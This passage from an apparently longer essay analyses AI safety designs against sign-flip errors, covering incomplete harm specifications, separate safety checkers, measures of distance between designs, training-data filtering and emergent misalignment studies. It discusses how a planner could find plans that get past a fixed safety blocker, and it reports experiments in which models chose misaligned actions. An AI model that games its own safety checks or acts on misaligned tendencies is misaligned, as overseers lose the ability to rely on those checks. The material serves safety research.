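Both sides have to consider how complete a description of harm can be. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that it can never be complete. Let O be the true classification of outcomes as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain someone is about O without the specification, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's main claim is that

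I(O;I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. In one of Young's examples, the uncertainty about a set of medical triage decisions is 0.8 bits and a system's specification removes 0.4, which leaves half.

The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes what it needs to show. Young reasons that because true harm is external to the specification, it must contain information the specification lacks. But a photocopy is separate from the original document and can still contain every word of it. The weaker claim, that any description people actually write will miss some harms, is plausible without a theorem.

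This weaker claim supports omitting the worst outcomes more than describing them. Suppose a description covers 99 of the 100 kinds of terrible outcome. An AI that relies on it for safety might still cause the missing one, while an AI with a flipped objective could pursue any of the 99. Gaps therefore make a description much less reliable as a safeguard but hardly any less dangerous after a flip. Young recommends human oversight and systems that can operate safely despite an incomplete specification. Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should avoid all impacts except approved ones is an attempt at such a system.

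However, Yudkowsky's design also requires somebody to describe what counts as an impact or as "death or worse", and those descriptions will have gaps too. Young suspects that physical harms are easier to specify than psychological ones. People who disagree about triage can still agree that a universe of torment is terrible, so a narrow ban on the most extreme outcomes might cover nearly all of them even if a general definition of harm is impossible.

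### A separate checker

A possible compromise is to keep the description out of the part of the AI that makes plans. Yudkowsky's 2022 list of corrigibility principles describes a separate component that answers yes-or-no safety questions about finished plans. It may think further ahead than the planner, but its answers only raise warnings, and the planner never uses them to improve a plan.

Suppose the checker tests whether a plan would cause death or something worse. If its answers flip, it rejects every harmless vaccine plan, and the operators quickly notice. It would also approve a plan for torment, but searching for a way to make a vaccine wouldn't lead the planner to propose one. The worst outcomes would require a further error that made the planner search for plans the checker rejects. Even then, the planner would probably settle on a plan that kills rather than torments, because the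 checker treats the two alike. A checker that graded severity would lose this advantage.

Bajgar and Horenovsky argue against relying on a separate blocker. If an AI is trying only to do its task, and a fixed blocker occasionally stops it, the AI has an incentive to find plans that get past the blocker. Suppose the blocker wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. A planner that submits a thousand different dangerous plans then has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore want the AI to pursue a combined score that includes the penalty for violating rights, so that it has no reason to trick its own safeguards. But this puts the description of rights violations back into the objective, where a single sign flip could make violating rights a goal.

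Adding the checker moves the hazard to its connection with the planner. Yudkowsky's restrictions are meant to keep that connection weak, but operators could undo them by asking for a new plan after every warning until one passes. The checker is most useful with a planner that stops at the first adequate plan and rarely triggers a warning. If a planner searches hard for the best plan and often triggers warnings, operators have reason to stop using that planner, because each retry gives a dangerous plan another chance to pass.

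## What distance between designs means, and whether trained models can have it

Yudkowsky asks for designs that are "widely separated in the design space" from the worst ones but does not say how to measure the separation. He mentions an "obvious metric on possibilities" and leaves readers to judge which changes are small. A flipped sign is clearly a small change, but it is much less clear how far a language model trained on many accounts of human misery is from −V.

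If distance meant difference in results, V and −V would be about as far apart as two objectives can be. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops such a distance for reward functions, which score an agent's steps much as a utility function scores outcomes. The distance is small exactly when an agent that optimises one function cannot do very badly by the other. In a test where a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, the estimated distance from the original reward was 1.26 for a reward with an extra, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. This kind of distance measures how much harm a change would do, but separation needs a measure of how easily the change could happen.

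### The shortest instruction

One candidate measure of distance uses Kolmogorov complexity, from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object y, written K(y), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y. The conditional version, K(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y given x as input. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* explains that turning one thing into a very different thing should require a complex program. A few lines of code can turn a photograph into its negative, but turning it into an unrelated photograph takes nearly as much code as producing the second photograph from scratch.

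To get −V from V, a program can run V on an outcome and put a minus sign in front of the answer. It never has to look inside V, so its length does not depend on how complicated V is. In an ordinary programming language it takes about a dozen characters, or roughly 100 bits. Calling this constant c,

K(−V | V) ≤ c

whether V takes a thousand bits to write down or a billion. If V is one part of a larger system, the instruction also has to say where V is. Picking out one part in a million takes 20 bits and one in a billion takes 30, so the distance hardly grows.

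The same argument applies to every objective, including the vaccine designer's T − I. No design can put much distance between an objective and its own negation. Separation has to mean that the negation is no worse than extinction, and that the designs that are worse lie somewhere else. For any system S,

K(−V | S) ≤ K(V | S) + c

K(V | S) ≤ K(−V | S) + c

because a program that finds either function can finish by adding a minus sign. The distances from S to V and to −V therefore differ by at most about 100 bits. On this measure, a design cannot be close to V and far from −V, which is Yudkowsky's objection to early value learning in mathematical form.

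A system can also be close to a terrible design other than −V. "Maximise pain" is much cruder than −V and probably takes far fewer bits to specify, but a universe arranged to achieve it would still be worse than extinction. The relevant distance is from S to the nearest such design, which may be much shorter than the distance to −V.

The measure can give different distances in the two directions. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) points out that every object is close to an empty file, because erasing is easy, but an empty file is not close to a long random one. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) therefore uses the larger of the two distances as its standard. For safety, the one-way distance is more useful, because the worry is that a vaccine designer will turn into a −V-maximiser, not the reverse. The one-way distance also fits Yudkowsky's claim that designers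 cannot keep a powerful AI far from causing extinction, since removing the AI's internal limiters is a deletion and needs only short instructions. Adding V to a system that has no trace of it takes as many bits as V itself.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. A short program can find the prime factors of a 600-digit number by trying every candidate, so the factors count as close to the number even if no computer could finish the search. It also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that someone could invent a language in which a chosen object has the description "0". Switching between reasonable languages hardly matters when the distance is a million bits, but it makes comparisons between two 100-bit edits meaningless.

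A more serious problem for a safety team is that no general procedure can calculate K. The team can prove that its design is close to a terrible one by finding a short program that turns the first into the second, but failing to find one does not prove that the designs are far apart, because the search may have missed it.

### The probability of the change

Distance could instead mean how unlikely a change is under a stated model of errors. The distance in bits is then −log₂ of the change's probability, so a one-in-a-million change is about 20 bits away.

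The two measures agree under one peculiar model of errors, in which an error is a program written by flipping coins and then run on the design. Bennett and colleagues show that the probability of getting from x to y is then about 2 to the power of −K(y|x). For a 100-bit edit, that is about one in 10³⁰. This is far too low for a sign error, because programmers don't write by flipping coins, and leaving out a minus sign is one of their most common mistakes.

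The distance between two designs can depend heavily on the choice of error model. If each stored copy of a sign has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, keeping three copies instead of one increases the distance for memory errors from 20 bits to 38, but it doesn't help if a programmer types the wrong sign. Assuming that errors are independent can also be misleading, since a single reorganisation of the code flipped two signs in the GPT-2 incident.

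This measure is the right one for a risk calculation, and it reflects the benefit of careful coding as well as of omitting V. But a team can model only the errors it has thought of, and Yudkowsky also wants protection against mistakes in the team's own reasoning. For those mistakes, the length of the shortest instruction is a reasonable substitute. It can't be used to calculate the probability of a 100-bit edit, but it does give some reason to expect that an accident won't write out a million bits of V.

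### Reading V off from the rest of the system

In the inequalities above, S is the whole system, not just its objective. A design that omits V from the objective may still contain it elsewhere, for instance in a model that predicts what people will ask for. The table compares three designs using invented lengths.

| Design | Instruction that leads to −V | Length |
|---|---|---|
| V is the objective | Negate the objective | 100 bits |
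| The objective omits V, but the system can predict what people want | Find the part that predicts what people want, and pursue the opposite | 500 bits |
| The objective omits V, and the system knows only chemistry | All of V, followed by an instruction to negate it | 1,000,000 bits |

Omission adds about 400 bits in the second design and nearly a million in the third. The 400 bits still help, but only by requiring one more error, whereas the chemistry system would need an error that nobody can plausibly make.

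When labels are merged, as in max(V, 0), the objective's distance from −V also depends on how much information it would take to restore the part of V's ranking that merging discards. If a short rule such as "more pain is always worse" restores most of it, merging the labels adds little distance. That rule is probably a good guide to the worst outcomes, since much of what people dread about torture is ordinary pain made more intense and impossible to escape. The commenter on Yudkowsky's page who doubted that an AI could learn values without disvalues was in effect arguing that restoring the discarded part would take little information.

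V may be hard to infer even from a complete record of human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Suppose someone always chooses a cheeseburger over no cheeseburger. He may like cheeseburgers and be good at getting what he likes, or he may hate them and always choose what he hates. Both explanations predict every choice he makes. Negating both the reward function and the planner turns one explanation into the other, so they are almost equally simple, and favouring simple explanations doesn't help a learner choose V over −V. The learner needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want.

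The missing assumptions put some distance between V and a system that has only records of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a full account of what people want needs a great deal of this extra information. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the account would have to state why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But they also hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will let an AI infer the rest, in which case the distance is short. A flipped AI would not need this much detail anyway, because knowing that people do not want to burn would be enough to produce something terrible.

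The result also shows another way a sign error could happen. If a programmer reversed the assumption that people tend to get what they want, the AI would infer −V and still predict behaviour perfectly. Checking its predictions would not reveal the mistake, but the cheeseburger test would.

### The amount of further training

In a language model, V is not written on any particular line, and there may be no single sign that reverses it. What the model knows and how it tends to behave are spread over billions of parameters. (Some people argue that training a trait into a language model makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, which they call the Waluigi effect. But as *thoughts on the waluigi effect* objects, a trait has no exact opposite in the way that a number does.)

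A more practical measure for such models is how much further training would turn one into another, counted in training steps or in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Researchers can measure this by experiment, which they can't do with Kolmogorov complexity, but the result depends on which text they use and which behaviour they test. As with Kolmogorov complexity, failing to find a shorter route proves little, since better-chosen text might have produced the change sooner.

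Language models learn from novels, news reports, medical advice and personal messages, all of which describe what people dread, so by default they resemble the second design in the table. To make a model more like the third, developers would have to keep knowledge of what people dread out of its training text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first flagged training documents that contained at least two technical terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. The other filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that a classifier classified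 as harmless.

The researchers tested the models on questions about harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. They therefore made a version that left out questions other models could answer from the options alone. Another version scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and on this one the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

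O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text, which resembles an accident more than an attack, restored none of the missing knowledge. These results are good for separation because they show that leaving material out can create a distance that later training does not quickly close. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1800 of the original training, which the researchers say is not very much in absolute terms.

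The filtered models could also use the missing information, and did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool may therefore be much closer to a dangerous design than the same model without one.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, instead of whole documents, to try to produce models that knew biology but not medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two tests of medical exam questions and slightly worse than usual on biology, with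 no loss in other subjects.

A model of this kind roughly approximates a vaccine designer that knows biology but little about patients. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as ordinary models, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. They also learned to refuse medical questions, and did so about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were separating familiar from unfamiliar material, which is easier than understanding it.

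This is close to what a merged label requires, which is that a system recognise a whole category without ranking its contents. If the same were true of suffering, developers could teach a model to avoid the subject without teaching it which parts are worst.

### Why suffering is harder to leave out

But suffering is a much broader subject than virology, and neither experiment tried to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any precise knowledge. That would fit the finding of Li and colleagues that including some toxic text in training made toxicity easier to control. Understanding what people dread is knowledge rather than a tendency, but it is imprecise and spread across many documents, so a filter would have to remove complaints about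 toothache as well as histories of torture.

A model can also learn a lot from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model inferred that the city was Paris and used this to answer other questions about it. A model that had never read a description of agony might infer a lot about it from what people flee, what they pay to avoid and which drugs they ask for.

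Even a successful filter would make the model much less useful. The model would struggle to understand a patient's report of side effects or an operator's reason for rejecting a plan. A narrow scientific system might manage without the filtered knowledge, but a general assistant probably could not.

### Tendencies are easier to change than knowledge

Developers also want to know how far a model is from misusing what it already knows. Tice and colleagues' work on text about AI is relevant to this question. Their baseline was an unfiltered model from the *Deep Ignorance* project, so the two projects can be roughly compared.

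In one version of their experiment, they added a billion tokens at the end of ordinary training, half of them documents about well-behaved AIs and half repeated from earlier training. After the usual training in helpful and safe behaviour, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. A model trained on about ten times as many such documents, spread throughout its training, did so 13.2% of the time. A small amount of text at the end therefore gave most of the benefit. Documents about misaligned AIs also had a larger effect when they came late, as measured before the safety training.

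The effect lasted through later training. After safety training, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AIs. The documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

Training on 300 million tokens did not fully restore missing biological knowledge, but 500 million tokens of stories and articles were enough to change how a model of the same size acted. The tests were too different to calculate a ratio. Still, it makes sense that tendencies would change with less training than knowledge does, because the model already knows how both well-behaved and badly behaved AIs act and only has to learn which to imitate. This helps developers who want to improve a model's behaviour, but it also means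 that a small amount of training may be enough to make a model behave badly.

Emergent misalignment gives an idea of how short that distance is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, use the term for broad but uneven misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on four families of models, and all four became less aligned on open-ended questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), five to ten steps of training on harmless text written by people were enough to make a model mildly incoherent and misaligned, while a small number of correct answers reversed the effect of the insecure code. Such reversals may be less complete than they look.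 *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model that gave misaligned answers to standard questions only 0.1% of the time after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. When the prompt resembled its earlier coding work, it still gave many misaligned answers on two of the eight questions. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment. None of these models was pursuing −V, so the experiments measure the distance to generally bad behaviour and not to the worst outcomes.

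### Separating aims from knowledge

If developers cannot remove knowledge of suffering from a general model, they can still try to keep that knowledge out of the model's objective. That would put the model in the second row of the table, where the worst outcomes require a wrong connection between the knowledge and the objective as well as a wrong sign. This would protect much less than ignorance would, but it would let the model understand people.

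One way to do this is to store the knowledge outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge and give it access to a database of that knowledge only when it works for trusted users. An AI that designs vaccines could look up descriptions of symptoms when its operators asked about side effects, but not while it searched for plans. Another method, gradient routing, is meant to confine what a network learns about a chosen subject to a chosen part of the network. Rathi and Radford note that it could in principle work even when developers have labelled the training text imperfectly. Gradient routing might let designers check whether the part of the network that selects actions depends on the part that holds knowledge about suffering.

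The objective would also have to avoid referring to the knowledge, which rules out instructions such as "do what people want". The separation between objective and knowledge is hard to verify in language models, because the same parameters hold both what a model has learned about people and how it tends to act.

The reward model used in training is a more promising place to start, since it is usually a separate network and its ratings come from labels that developers choose. They could merge labels there and leave the language model's knowledge unchanged. Suppose that training penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, as GPT-2's did, with a penalty strength of 0.1, and that the sign of the ratings flips. Suppose also that the starting model is 1000 times as likely to produce a mildly bad answer as a terrible one. If both answers have the same rating, the ratio is still 1000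 to 1 after training on the flipped ratings. If the terrible answer was rated one point lower before the flip, that training multiplies its probability relative to the mild one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes it 22 times as likely as the mild one. With merged labels, a reversed model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the tendencies it had before this training, which gives developers another reason to shape those tendencies early.
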